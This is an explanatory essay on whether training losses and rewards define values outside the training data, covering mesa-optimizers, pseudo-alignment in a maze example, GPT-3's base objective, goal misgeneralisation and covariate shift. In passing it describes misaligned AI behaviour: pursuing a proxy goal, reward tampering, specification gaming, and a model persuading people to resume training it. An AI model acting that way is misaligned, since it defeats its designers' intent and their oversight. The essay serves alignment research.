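# Do training losses and rewards have values outside the training data?

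## Training signals and the question of what they say about new situations

Training adjusts a machine-learning model to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, or to raise a reward, which measures how well the model acted. Engineers compute losses and rewards on limited training data, then release the model for use, where it meets many situations the data did not include. Researchers in AI safety often ask whether a released model still follows the objective it was trained on. In asking this, they assume that the objective has values in situations outside the training data, which is less obvious than it seems.

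### How a signal changes a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them (Brown, Mann et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Training sets these numbers in small steps. The computer feeds the model an example and passes the output to a loss function, which compares it with a target and returns a single number. The target comes from a label source, which can be a dataset, a person, a program, or the next word of a text. Backpropagation then works backwards through the network, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the loss (IBM, *What is a loss function?*). Finally, gradient descent moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The cycle repeats until the loss is small enough.

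Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*, which currently equals 2. The training example has input 2 and target 6. The model outputs 4, so the squared-error loss is (4 − 6)² = 4. The slope of this loss with respect to *w* is −8, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves from 2 to 2.4, the output rises to 4.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. After enough examples in which the target is three times the input, *w* settles at 3. If a user later enters 10, the model outputs 30. Nobody supplies a target for this input, so no program computes a loss and *w* stays at 3.

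Reinforcement learning replaces the target with a reward. The model, called a policy in this setting, takes an action in a situation, and some process then assigns a number as the reward. The training algorithm changes the parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely and actions followed by low rewards become less likely. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt at a task. Most reinforcement learning is designed to achieve a high expected return, which is the average over the attempts that the training setup tends to produce.

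In the standard arrangement, all of this stops when training stops. Using the released model does not change its parameters. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, describes their pre-training as static and treats continual learning as a research direction for remedying this. Providers do update deployed models, but according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), they do so centrally every few weeks or months, not after each exchange with a user. Between updates, people may still use a loss or reward to evaluate the model, but it no longer changes the model.

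The word "loss" covers two different things, and so does "reward". Alex Turner's *Four usages of "loss" in AI* (2022) distinguishes the loss computations that a machine physically carries out during training from the mathematical function they implement. His example is MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The idealised problem consists of the images, their correct labels and a formula for scoring guesses. During a training run, a computer applies that formula to particular guesses about particular images. Turner says the same distinction applies to reward. Here, "reward signal" means the numbers actually given to a model's behaviour during training, and "reward function" means a rule that assigns a number to every situation and action in some stated set. Every reinforcement learning run produces a reward signal, but whether there is also a reward function, and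 which situations and actions it covers, depends on where the numbers came from.

### Total and partial functions

In mathematics, a function is total on a set if it has a value for every member, and partial if it has values for only some. Division is partial on pairs of numbers. The pair (6, 3) gives 2, but (6, 0) has no value because no number multiplied by zero makes 6. Whether a function is total depends on the set as much as on the rule. Division is total on the set of pairs whose second number is not zero.

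Another way to extend a partial function is to stipulate values where it is undefined, since the function itself does not determine them. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, sets any number divided by zero equal to zero, so division in Lean is defined for every pair of numbers. This is harmless and convenient, but ordinary arithmetic did not force Lean's designers to choose zero, and a different convention would also have agreed with every division anyone had done before.

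Squared error, the loss in the example above, is defined for every pair of numbers, since any output can be subtracted from any target. Of all the situations a model might meet, the reward signal from a training run has values only for those that came up during the run.

Training data are drawn from a training distribution, which determines the range of situations that come up and how often each does. A new input can still be well within that distribution, such as a sentence GPT-3 never saw from a website much like thousands it did see. A text in a notation that somebody invents next year would be off-distribution. Training gave no signal for either input, though people feel far surer what the signal would have been for the first.

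### The base objective and two kinds of alignment

The vocabulary for asking whether a model follows its training objective comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). A training process searches for parameter settings that score well, and they considered the possibility that it might settle on a model that also runs a search. Such a model would look through possible actions or plans for those that score well by some standard represented inside the model. They called this kind of model a mesa-optimizer, and its internal standard the mesa-objective. Most things that work well don't search for anything themselves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a good design.

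Hubinger and colleagues use "base objective" to mean whatever criterion the training process used to select between possible models. In reinforcement learning, they say, it is generally the expected return. Programmers specify the base objective, either directly or by training another model to supply it. They do not specify the mesa-objective, which is whichever internal standard happened to produce good performance in training, so the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on past training data but not robustly on data it might later be given in testing, deployment or further training.

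Their illustration is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The reward function gives 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. As it happens, every door in the training mazes is red, so a rule that gives 1 for reaching anything red would have issued exactly the same rewards. Now someone puts the trained agent in a maze where the doors are blue and some of the other objects are red. If it heads for the blue door, it is robustly aligned. If it heads for a red object, it is pseudo-aligned: it has kept its skill at navigating mazes and uses it to reach the wrong thing. (It might also just blunder about, which would be a failure of skill.)

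Both definitions compare two objectives on inputs outside training. On the training data, the robustly aligned agent and the pseudo-aligned one may be indistinguishable, since both collect full reward. They differ only in the mazes with blue doors, where telling them apart requires both the value that the agent's own objective assigns to reaching a red object and the value that the base objective assigns to it. The first is determined by the agent's parameters, though it may be hard to discover. The second can't be determined by examining the agent. Hubinger and colleagues observe that once training is over, the model's output "no longer depends on the base objective".

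The second value seems easy to find in the maze because the example comes with a rule in words, and "reached a door" applies to blue doors as readily as to red ones. The paper's analogy with evolution also has such a rule. To a first approximation, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and people who decide not to have children do badly by that standard in circumstances no ancestor faced. Readers accept this judgment because they can count reproductive success in any environment. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison only as an evocative analogy, but it shows how naturally people apply a selection criterion to new conditions once they have a general description of it.

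### The question about GPT-3

GPT-3 has no such convenient description. On 10 November 2021 the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* on the AI Alignment Forum. He was trying to imagine GPT-3 failing in the way that Hubinger and colleagues had described. It would have to perform much worse in some use than it did in training, as judged by the base objective. But judging its performance on a prompt outside the training dataset requires a base objective that applies outside the dataset. If the objective makes sense only for the dataset, he concluded, such a failure is "impossible by definition". He listed several candidate objectives, from plain next-word prediction to prediction on the assumption that the text is a random draw from the training data, and he did not find it obvious which was right.

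Let *B* be the base objective, *M* the model's learned objective, and *T* the set of situations that occurred in training. A model is pseudo-aligned if *M* and *B* agree on *T* but *M*(*x*) differs from *B*(*x*) for some *x* outside *T*. If *B* is a partial function with values only on *T*, then *B*(*x*) does not exist outside *T*, so no model can be pseudo-aligned. Robust alignment then also fails to distinguish between models that fit the training data. If it means agreement wherever *B* has a value, all of them have it, including the agent that chases red objects, and if it means agreement on situations outside *T*, none of them do.

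Few people would accept either result for the maze, where the agent that runs past the blue door has clearly gone wrong. But that judgement depends on having the rule in words. If the rule were lost and only the reward signal survived, we would have a long list of attempts, each marked 1 or 0. Hubinger and colleagues compare two rules that fit such a list, the door rule and the red rule, but at least two others fit it equally well.

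| What the agent reaches | Occurred in training? | "A door" | "Anything red" | "A red door" | "A door or anything red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red door | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A blue door | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A red object that is not a door | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With two kinds of new situation and two possible rewards, there are four ways to complete the list. With twenty kinds, there are more than a million. An agent that counts as robustly aligned under one completion counts as pseudo-aligned under another. The extension problem is the question of what, if anything, fixes the base objective's values on situations outside training. The answer might be a rule the programmers wrote down, the programmers' intentions, the dispositions of the people who gave the ratings, or nothing.

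Kokotajlo had a similar doubt about reinforcement learning. An expected return is an average over some set of situations. An average over the training environment doesn't cover deployment, and once the model is deployed and nobody is updating its parameters, there seems to be no return to average. He remarked that at most the model could get some return by persuading people to start updating it again.

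In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo considers a trained policy that behaves competently but undesirably in a new environment, and proposes classifying such cases by the reward function used in training. The designers specified the reward badly if that function would give the bad behaviour a high reward, and the policy learned the wrong goal if it would give a low one. Ngo points out that this requires someone to evaluate the original reward function in the new environment. That is reasonable when the environments are similar, as when a program trained to play Go against other programs meets a human opponent. But when a policy moves from a simulation to the real world, there may be many reasonable ways to generalise the original function, even for human evaluators. These may assign different rewards to the same behaviour, which blurs the line between the two failures.

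One reply is that the problem does not arise for many models, because their loss is a formula that a computer can evaluate on any input, whether or not the input was in training. Cross-entropy, for example, scores a language model by the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. On this view, only ratings from people leave gaps, because a rating exists only where somebody gave one.

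## The argument that the problem is illusory, premise by premise

People who think that a loss formula leaves no gaps usually say so in a sentence or two. Written out in steps, their reasoning goes roughly like this (the wording is a reconstruction):

1. The base objective is the loss formula.
2. The loss formula returns a number for any input.
3. An objective that returns a number for an input has a determinate value there.
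4. Therefore the base objective already has a determinate value for every input, and nothing needs extending.

If the three premises are true and the words mean the same thing in every line, the conclusion follows. The base objective would then be a total function. The question of whether GPT-3 is pseudo-aligned would have an answer, even if nobody could find it in practice, and Kokotajlo's worry about prompts outside the dataset would disappear.

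### Grounds for the premises

Premise 1 matches a common way of speaking. Hubinger and colleagues describe inner alignment as the problem of aligning a mesa-optimizer's objective with "the specified loss function", a phrase they use in place of "base objective". In their maze example, the base objective is a one-line rule. But their general definition allows any criterion that selects a model, and such a criterion might include the training data as well as the formula. A commenter on *Four usages of loss in AI* pointed out that people often use "loss function" to refer to a dataset's labels too. The argument works only if "loss function" means the formula alone, because the labelled data cover only the cases that somebody labelled.

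Premise 2 is based on everyday experience with code. A loss formula is a few lines of a program, and a programmer can run those lines again on data that did not exist during training. The formula for squared error, for example, contains no reference to a particular dataset or date.

Authors rarely state premise 3, but research on goal misgeneralisation depends on it. A model misgeneralises its goal when it stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than its training objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this for an agent with a training utility *U*, which stands for a reward or a loss. The agent must behave optimally by *U* on the training distributions, but on some new distributions it must behave optimally by a different utility and do very badly by *U*. Checking that it does very badly requires working out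 its expected *U* outside the training distributions, and the expected *U* of the best possible policy there. Both values exist in this framework because *U* is a variable with stated inputs in a causal diagram of the environment, so it takes a value however the environment changes.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same assumption. It defines a proxy goal as a reward function that leads to much the same optimal behaviour as the true goal in most training situations and to radically different behaviour in some new ones. The comparison makes sense only if the true goal ranks actions in the new situations. A mathematical model may stipulate a function that does this, much as Lean stipulates a result for division by zero, but that doesn't settle whether an actual training run comes with such a function.

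### The companion argument about ratings

Ratings from people seem to invite the opposite conclusion. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on scores that its staff gave to 50,000 answers. The reasoning, again a reconstruction, is this:

- (a) The base objective consists of the ratings that people gave.
- (b) A rating is an event. It happens when a particular person judges a particular answer.
- (c) Where no rating took place, there is no value.
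- (d) Therefore the base objective has no values beyond the rated answers, and elsewhere a model can neither follow it nor depart from it.

Together, the two arguments divide training signals into formulas, which have values everywhere, and ratings, which have values only where somebody supplied them.

Researchers do sometimes reason about ratings that nobody gave. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* discusses cases in which InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human feedback, answered when it could have politely declined. These answers could have been examples of goal misgeneralisation or of specification gaming, in which a model earns high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. One proposal for deciding between the two was to ask whether the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model had learned the wrong goal, and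 if not, it had gamed its specification.

If the companion argument is right, this proposal fails wherever no labeller ever saw a refusal, because there is no reaction to consult. The post gives another reason for caution. InstructGPT's developers guessed that even the answers the model did give would have received widely varying scores from different labellers.

### Four ways to have a value

Both arguments depend on what it means for an objective to "have a value" somewhere. A thermometer in a greenhouse, for example, can have a value in at least four senses.

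A *computable value* is the value a procedure would return, whether or not anyone carries the procedure out. For example, if nobody looked at a thermometer at three in the morning, the number someone would have seen by looking is a computable value.

At seven, the gardener checked the temperature and wrote 4°C in a notebook. That number is an *issued value*, one that somebody or something actually gave. A reward signal consists entirely of issued values.

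At noon, the sun shone directly on the thermometer, which showed 31°C while the air was at 24°C. The *correct value* was 24°C because the gardener wanted the air temperature. Correctness depends on a standard, so if the gardener had wanted the temperature of the thermometer's glass, 31°C might have been right.

In the evening, a thermostat wired to the thermometer registered 3°C and switched on a heater. That reading was an *effective value* because it changed something, whereas the notebook entry at seven had no effect on the greenhouse. A training signal's value is effective if it changes the model.

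The issued value and the computable value can also differ in machine learning. In a footnote to *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo mentions reward tampering, in which a policy interferes with the process that produces its reward. The policy might then receive a high reward for behaviour that the original reward function would score very low.

An example from Friedl and colleagues shows that a reward can be computable without being correct. They imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's report. It could be trained with a reward of 1 when its answer matches the measurement in the report, or when its answer matches observations from a different station. While the instruments work and the two places have the same weather, both checks give the same rewards. Then the first station's anemometer, which measures wind speed, jams and always shows "no wind". On a stormy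 day, the check against the report gives the answer "no wind" a reward of 1, and the check against the other station gives it 0. Both checks return a number for every answer, but if the standard is what the weather was actually like, only the second number is correct.

A correct value can also exist where the developers cannot compute it. In the same example, the reports contain no measurement of sunshine. Either the sun was shining or it wasn't, so an answer about sunshine is right or wrong, but the developers cannot check the answer directly or make the reward depend directly on whether it is right.

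The difference between issued and effective values comes from the order of events in training. *Models don't get reward* says that in basic reinforcement learning, the model is scored after it acts and does not receive the score as an input. The score affects the model only by changing its parameters.

A commenter on the post pointed out that many of the more complicated methods add a second learned component, which trains directly on the rewards and helps determine how the policy changes. Other systems, called decision transformers, do take reward as an input.

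Many issued values have no such effect. Developers routinely compute a model's loss on text held back from training, to see how well it predicts unfamiliar material, and don't use these losses to adjust the parameters. Other values have only a small effect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* considers training in which the situations that separate the true goal from a proxy are rare. A policy that pursues the proxy then scores almost as well on average as one that pursues the true goal, even though some rewards issued in training distinguished the two goals.

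### Which sense the argument needs

The premise that the formula returns a number for any input means only that a value can be computed. It does not establish whether anyone ran the formula, whether the number would be correct, or whether it affected the model.

Many other formulas also have computable values outside the training data. For example, one formula equals cross-entropy on every text in GPT-3's training data and returns 7 for every other text. It agrees with cross-entropy wherever training applied it, but under it GPT-3 does equally well on every new text, whatever it predicts. Nobody would judge GPT-3 by this formula, but the reason cannot be that it lacks values, since it returns a number for any text. A defender of the argument will answer that OpenAI's engineers used cross-entropy and never thought of the other formula. That is a fair answer, but it relies on what the engineers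 wrote or intended, and so on the premise that the base objective is the formula they chose.

Computable values alone don't show that nothing needs extending. Someone who asks whether a released model still follows its objective may want a standard for judging what the model does, which requires the objective to have correct values in the new situation. Or they may want to know what training taught the model to do there, which is a question about effective values.

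The argument moves from a computable value to a correct or effective one in premise 3, where "determinate value" can mean either. If it means a computable value, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion is only that a program would print a number. If it means a correct or effective value, the conclusion would eliminate the extension problem, but premise 3 then needs support that premise 2 does not provide.

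The companion argument uses "value" in another sense, counting only values that have been issued. In that sense cross-entropy has gaps too, because no computer has ever evaluated it on many texts. If computable values count, an unrated answer might also have a value, provided that asking a person is a procedure that would return one. So the contrast between formulas and ratings comes partly from applying a stricter test to ratings.

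There may still be a real difference between them. Under *Four usages of loss in AI*, a commenter argued that people could serve as a loss function for the goal "write good novels", although each evaluation would take as long as it takes several people to read a novel and combine their scores. Another commenter thought that readers would have to reflect for years before their ratings were worth optimising. A reader's opinion of a novel may change over time, unlike the result of a formula.

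### Two answers from the forums

Some of the disagreement in online discussions comes from people using different senses of "value". One respondent to *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* chose the candidate objective that treats every text as a random draw from the training data, which Kokotajlo had called the best in some sense. The respondent agreed with Kokotajlo that this objective leaves GPT-3's performance undefined on prompts outside the dataset, but found that harmless. In the respondent's view, people can discuss what training signal GPT-3 *would* have received on text it never trained on, but there is "no fact of the matter" about what signal it did receive.

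A signal that a model received is an issued value, and the respondent is right that training issued none for the unseen text. The lack of one is harmless for someone reconstructing the history of the training run. But Kokotajlo wanted to say whether GPT-3 had done badly on a new prompt. For that he needed a correct value, which the respondent did not discuss.

The other exchange took place in January 2023, under a post by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah was criticising attempts to classify failures by comparing a model's behaviour with its designers' objective. The trouble, in Shah's view, is that nobody knows what rewards the designers "would have" provided in situations that did not occur in training, so one must first choose a particular hypothetical situation in which they provide them. A commenter replied that we often do know, because we can query the reward function, the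 reward model or the human labellers. To query something is to run a procedure and see what comes back, so this is a claim about computable values, with people included among the procedures. (The commenter went on to deny that such values have any causal influence on the finished model, which is a claim about effective values.)

The two positions are compatible. Training may have issued no signal for a text even though someone could compute one for it today.

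### How to test the premises

The base objective is just the loss formula only if the formula alone determines which model training selects. We can test this by holding the formula fixed, changing something else, such as the labels, and checking whether training still selects the same model.

To test whether the formula returns a number for any input, we need to list everything it takes in and ask what would supply each item in a situation outside training. Cross-entropy, game scores and reward models take in different things, so each signal needs its own check.

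Two tests apply to the claim that returning a number amounts to having a determinate value. The test for correct values is whether the procedure ever runs without error but returns a number that the designers would reject. The test for effective values is whether training would have produced a different model if the formula's results had been different everywhere outside the training data.

The companion argument's claim that there is no value without a rating depends on how consistently raters would score an unrated answer. To test this, raters could score such an answer and then score it again a month later, and other raters could score it too. If the scores agree, a rating that nobody gave is much like the thermometer reading at three in the morning. If the scores vary widely, there may be no single score that the raters would have given.

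## Cross-entropy and the target it needs

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with the cross-entropy loss. For an input *x* and a target *y*, it is

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to *y* after receiving *x*, and the logarithm is the natural one. A model that gives the target a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. At a probability of one half the loss is 0.69, and at one in a hundred it is 4.61.

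Cross-entropy takes a prediction and a target, *y*. The model can compute a prediction from any input in the right format, but the target has to come from a label source. Like squared error, cross-entropy is defined for every pair of prediction and target. (A probability of exactly 0 would make the loss infinite, but the usual method of turning a network's raw scores into probabilities never produces one.) It is not defined for an input alone, because the formula also needs *y*.

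PyTorch, a widely used programming library, implements cross-entropy as *CrossEntropyLoss*. According to its documentation, the function needs both the model's scores and a target. Where programmers have no label, they can enter a placeholder, −100 by default, and the function leaves that position out of the loss and averages over the rest. If every position holds the placeholder, the averaging formula divides zero by zero.

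PyTorch also does not check whether the targets make sense. A target can be a set of probabilities instead of a single class, and an example in the documentation fills one with random numbers, some negative and some greater than 1. These are not valid probabilities, so the loss is not meaningful, but PyTorch still returns 4.64 without an error message.

### A photograph of a chair

Suppose a user gives a photograph of a chair to a classifier trained to sort photographs into cats, dogs and birds. The classifier outputs 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for bird. The loss and the change that a training step would make both depend on which target somebody supplies.

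| Target | Loss | Effect of a training step on this photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.36 | Raises "cat" |
| Dog | 1.61 | Raises "dog" |
| Bird | 2.30 | Raises "bird" |
| One third each | 1.42 | Lowers "cat", raises the other two |

The formula doesn't determine which of these rows to use. The classifier has no output for "chair", the label a person would naturally give. Some developers would want the classifier to be as unsure as possible about chairs and would pick the last row. Others would leave the photograph unlabelled, or add a fourth class called "other" and train again. Developers could make any of these decisions about what the classifier should do with chairs while using the same loss function.

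One way to avoid the decision is to let the classifier label the photograph itself. A program draws a label at random according to the classifier's own probabilities, so that "cat" comes up 70% of the time, and computes the loss against that label. The expected loss is

0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80

which is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. This gives a number for every input, but the number contains no information about whether the classifier is right. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 1 has an entropy of 0, and so does one that gives "bird" a probability of 1, even if the photograph shows a cat.

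These self-supplied labels would not teach the classifier anything on average. When the label comes out as "cat", a training step pushes the score for "cat" up, and when it comes out as "dog" or "bird", the step pushes it down. Because the labels come up exactly as often as the classifier predicts, the expected push is zero. If the program always used the most likely label instead, each step would make the classifier more confident that the chair is a cat. (Some methods do reward models for their own confidence or agreement, as a later section describes.)

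### Text that exists and text still being written

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is the text so far, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words. In a finished text, every token is the target for the tokens before it, so nobody has to label the text. A novel published next year, for example, will have a target at every position. This is probably why cross-entropy seems to need only an input.

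Brown and colleagues computed this loss for GPT-3 on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet. They reported it as a perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. GPT-3's perplexity was 20.5, so its average loss was about 3.0. They left out several other collections because GPT-3's training data included them. A defender of the formula could fairly cite this result as a loss value computed outside the training data, with targets supplied by the text itself.

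When a user types a question, however, every token except the last has a target, because the model hasn't written the answer yet. Suppose the question is "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and the model writes "Ag", which is silver, with a probability of 0.99. A program can then compute the loss on the model's own answer, which is 0.01. The loss would be the same if the model had written "Au" with the same probability. It measures only the probability the model gave its answer, because the model has again supplied its own labels.

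Somebody could write a reference answer and use that as the target. This works well for the symbol for gold, since nearly everyone would write the same thing, but for most prompts people would write different things. Even a fill-in-the-blank test has this problem. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the final word of a passage. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a language model has no way of knowing that the missing word ends the sentence, so it also gives probability to words that would validly continue the passage. The test's makers had decided which valid continuations counted, and without examples GPT-3 had no information about that decision. When Brown and colleagues put several solved examples before each question to show the format, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%.

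### Readings of GPT-3's objective

The candidate objectives Kokotajlo listed in *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* all use the same formula, but they differ in where the target comes from and how much each text counts.

The simplest training objective is to predict the next word. In a passage from an existing book, the target is the word the author wrote next, but a prompt that a user has just typed has no next word to use as a target.

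A second candidate also supposes that the text is typical of the internet in 2019. The target then becomes a set of probabilities for how text of that kind would continue. This covers many prompts that OpenAI never collected, because people can sensibly ask how a 2019 web page would have continued a recipe or a football report. Oddly, if most pages in 2019 answered a question wrongly, the wrong answer is the better prediction. And if a prompt describes an election held in 2024, someone has to decide whether a 2019 page containing it would have been a forecast, a short story or a hoax.

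Kokotajlo's third candidate replaces the typical internet with a random draw from *D*, the dataset that OpenAI assembled, using OpenAI's weights. The target probability for a word after a given prompt is

(weight of the prompt followed by that word) ÷ (total weight of the prompt in *D*)

For a prompt that never occurs in *D*, this is zero divided by zero, which gives a precise meaning to his remark that the objective is undefined there.

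Even where the target exists, it depends on how the training text is weighted. OpenAI's engineers sampled text they considered better more often than its size would suggest. According to Brown and colleagues, Wikipedia made up 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens they had collected, and training went through it 3.4 times. Training went through the filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, only 0.44 times. A Wikipedia passage therefore counted nearly eight times as much as a Common Crawl passage. Suppose the words "the chair was" occurred three times in *D*, twice on Common Crawl pages followed by "empty" and once on Wikipedia followed by "vacant". Counting occurrences gives "empty" a probability of 0.67. OpenAI's weights give it (2 × 0.44) ÷ (2 × 0.44 + 3.4), or about 0.21.

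The same figures explain why Kokotajlo proposed a fourth candidate, in which *D* includes only the text that GPT-3 processed. A rate of 0.44 means that training never reached at least 56% of the Common Crawl data, or about 230 billion tokens. It also missed more than half of one of the two collections of books. The fourth candidate removes the targets and weights that the unprocessed text has under the third.

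The table compares what the four candidates supply as a target, assuming that the wording in question occurs nowhere else in the data.

| Objective | A page in *D* that training never reached | A book outside *D* | A user's new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word | The page's next word | The book's next word | Nothing |
| ... in typical 2019 internet text | How such text usually continues | How such text usually continues | How such text usually continues, if people can agree on it |
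| ... in a weighted draw from *D* | The page's next word | Nothing | Nothing |
| ... in the text actually processed | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The candidates that describe the training run most closely cover the fewest situations. The only one that gives a target for a user's question requires judging what is typical. OpenAI's engineers chose cross-entropy, but that choice is compatible with every row of the table.

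One respondent to Kokotajlo's post thought that asking for GPT-3's base objective was the wrong question, and preferred to ask for its "training story", an account of what sort of model the developers wanted and why training would produce that model rather than another. Such an account could well be more useful. It would also have to include what the developers wanted on new prompts, which the formula doesn't specify.

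### Whether the weights matter

Training lowers an average of many losses. If *w*(*x*) is the share of training spent on input *x*, and *q*(*y* | *x*) is how often *y* was the target for it, the average is

Σ *w*(*x*) Σ *q*(*y* | *x*) × (−log *p*(*y* | *x*))

where the outer sum runs over inputs and the inner sum over targets. To evaluate this on a new range of situations, someone needs targets and also weights that say how much each situation counts.

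Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth discussed whether the weights affect which model is best in the comments under Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). Hubinger called an objective "outer aligned" if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, does what its designers want. Wentworth objected that even unlimited training data may differ from what the model meets in deployment. If a situation is rare in training but common in deployment, a model that behaves badly in it could still score very well in training.

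Hubinger replied that by unlimited data he meant all the training and deployment data. In supervised learning, where every input comes with a target, he thought the proportions "shouldn't matter", because a perfectly optimal model has to be optimal on every data point. He accepted that reinforcement learning is more complicated, and said that there the model should be optimal for its deployment environment.

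The formula partly supports him. For any single input, the inner sum is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of the targets (*p*(*y* | *x*) = *q*(*y* | *x*)). This is true for any positive weight, since doubling an input's weight doubles the loss from a mistake there but doesn't change the best prediction. A model flexible enough to treat every input separately can therefore make the best prediction for all of them.

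Wentworth's answer was that identical inputs do not always have identical targets. His example is a model that predicts cancer from MRI scans. A scan doesn't contain enough information to determine whether a patient has cancer, so with unlimited data the same image would come from some patients with cancer and some without. The model has to rely on how often patients with that image have cancer, which may differ between training and deployment. Suppose that an image is equally common in both, but 20% of the patients with it have cancer in the training hospitals and 60% do in the hospital that buys the model. The best prediction for that image is 50% if a quarter of the pooled data comes from training, and about 21% if 98% of it does. The best prediction here depends on the proportions of training and deployment data, even for a perfect learner with unlimited data.

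Wentworth added that real models do not treat every input separately. Two different images that a model cannot tell apart act like one image with mixed labels. Hubinger replied that he wanted a definition of outer alignment that excluded generalisation problems, so the definition was meant to assume them away.

Hubinger's definition is reasonable, but a model can be optimal on the deployment data only if each deployment input has a target. The definition assumes that correct targets exist outside the training data and doesn't say what determines them. For the MRI scans, the target is determined by whether the patient has cancer. For the chair, and for most questions a user might ask GPT-3, someone would have to choose the target.

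### Assuming that one rule holds everywhere

Statisticians call the most natural assumption for extending a loss to new inputs *covariate shift*. Under this assumption, the range of inputs, *w*(*x*), changes between training and deployment, but the rule linking inputs to targets, *q*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. For example, the buyer's hospital might see older patients, but any given scan would indicate cancer with the same probability as before.

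Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied cross-entropy-type losses under this assumption in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They also assumed that the model is *well-specified*, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule exactly. Under both assumptions and some technical conditions, they proved that minimising the ordinary loss on the training data, without reweighting, gives the best guarantee on the new inputs that any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. They think large modern models come close to being well-specified because such models can represent so many different rules.

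Their error rate also shows how the training inputs constrain the new ones. With *n* training examples, the extra loss on the new inputs shrinks in proportion to

Tr(*I*ₜ *I*ₛ⁻¹) ÷ *n*

where *I*ₛ and *I*ₜ measure how much the training inputs and the new inputs reveal about the parameters. For a model that multiplies its input by *w*, with some random noise in the targets, each of these is the average of the squared inputs. If every training input is 2 and every new input is 10, the ratio is 100 ÷ 4 = 25, so the extra loss is 25 times what it would have been with training inputs of 10. If every training input is 0, the ratio has no value, because zero times anything is zero and the data reveal nothing about *w*.

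All this depends on the true rule being multiplication by some number. A rule that triples inputs up to 5 and returns 15 for anything larger would have produced the same training data. A model trained on inputs of 2 would predict 30 for an input of 10, but the correct answer would be 15. The covariate shift assumption still holds, since the same rule covers every input, but the assumption that the rule is multiplication by some number fails.

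When no parameter setting reproduces the rule, the proportions of different inputs in the training data matter again. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two kinds of scan, one with a 10% chance of cancer and the other with a 70% chance. The best single prediction is 16% if the first kind makes up nine tenths of the scans and 64% if it makes up one tenth, even though the chance of cancer for each kind stays the same. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this point to Shimodaira (2000), who corrects for the change in proportions by weighting each training example according to how much more common its input is in deployment than in training. Hubinger's claim that proportions don't matter is therefore correct for well-specified models under covariate shift, and Wentworth's objection applies when either condition fails.

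Covariate shift alone does not guarantee that a learner can predict accurately on new inputs, even when they lie close to the training inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) describes a case in which the training inputs are the odd-numbered points along a line, all labelled 0, and the new inputs are the even-numbered points between them. The even points might all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. Either way, a single rule covers the whole line and agrees with every training label, so covariate shift holds, however close together the points are. A learner that receives the labelled odd points and the unlabelled even points has the same information in both cases. Whatever it predicts, its error rates on the even points in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time. The paper turns this into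 a theorem that covers every learning method and any amount of data.

This is the same problem as in the maze with the red doors, but in a form that permits a proof. Assuming that the same rule applies everywhere narrows the possible targets only where the training data have already narrowed the rule. Nobody labelled chairs when training the classifier of cats, dogs and birds, so any label somebody now gives chairs is consistent with the assumption that they follow the same rule as before.

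### A bound with an unmeasurable term

A well-known result shows how much of the error on new inputs people can measure without labels, and what is left over. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered classifiers that answer yes or no, such as spam filters, and counted mistakes instead of using cross-entropy. Engineers train a filter on the email of existing users, called the source, and then give it to a new user, called the target (here meaning a set of situations, not a label). If the filter comes from a fixed set of possible filters, then

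error on target ≤ error on source + ½*d* + λ

The engineers can measure the source error from their labelled email. The divergence *d* measures how much the two mailboxes differ for filters of this kind. It is twice the largest change, from one mailbox to the other, in how often any two such filters disagree. Estimating it takes no labels, since a program only has to check where filters disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single filter of this kind can achieve on the two mailboxes.

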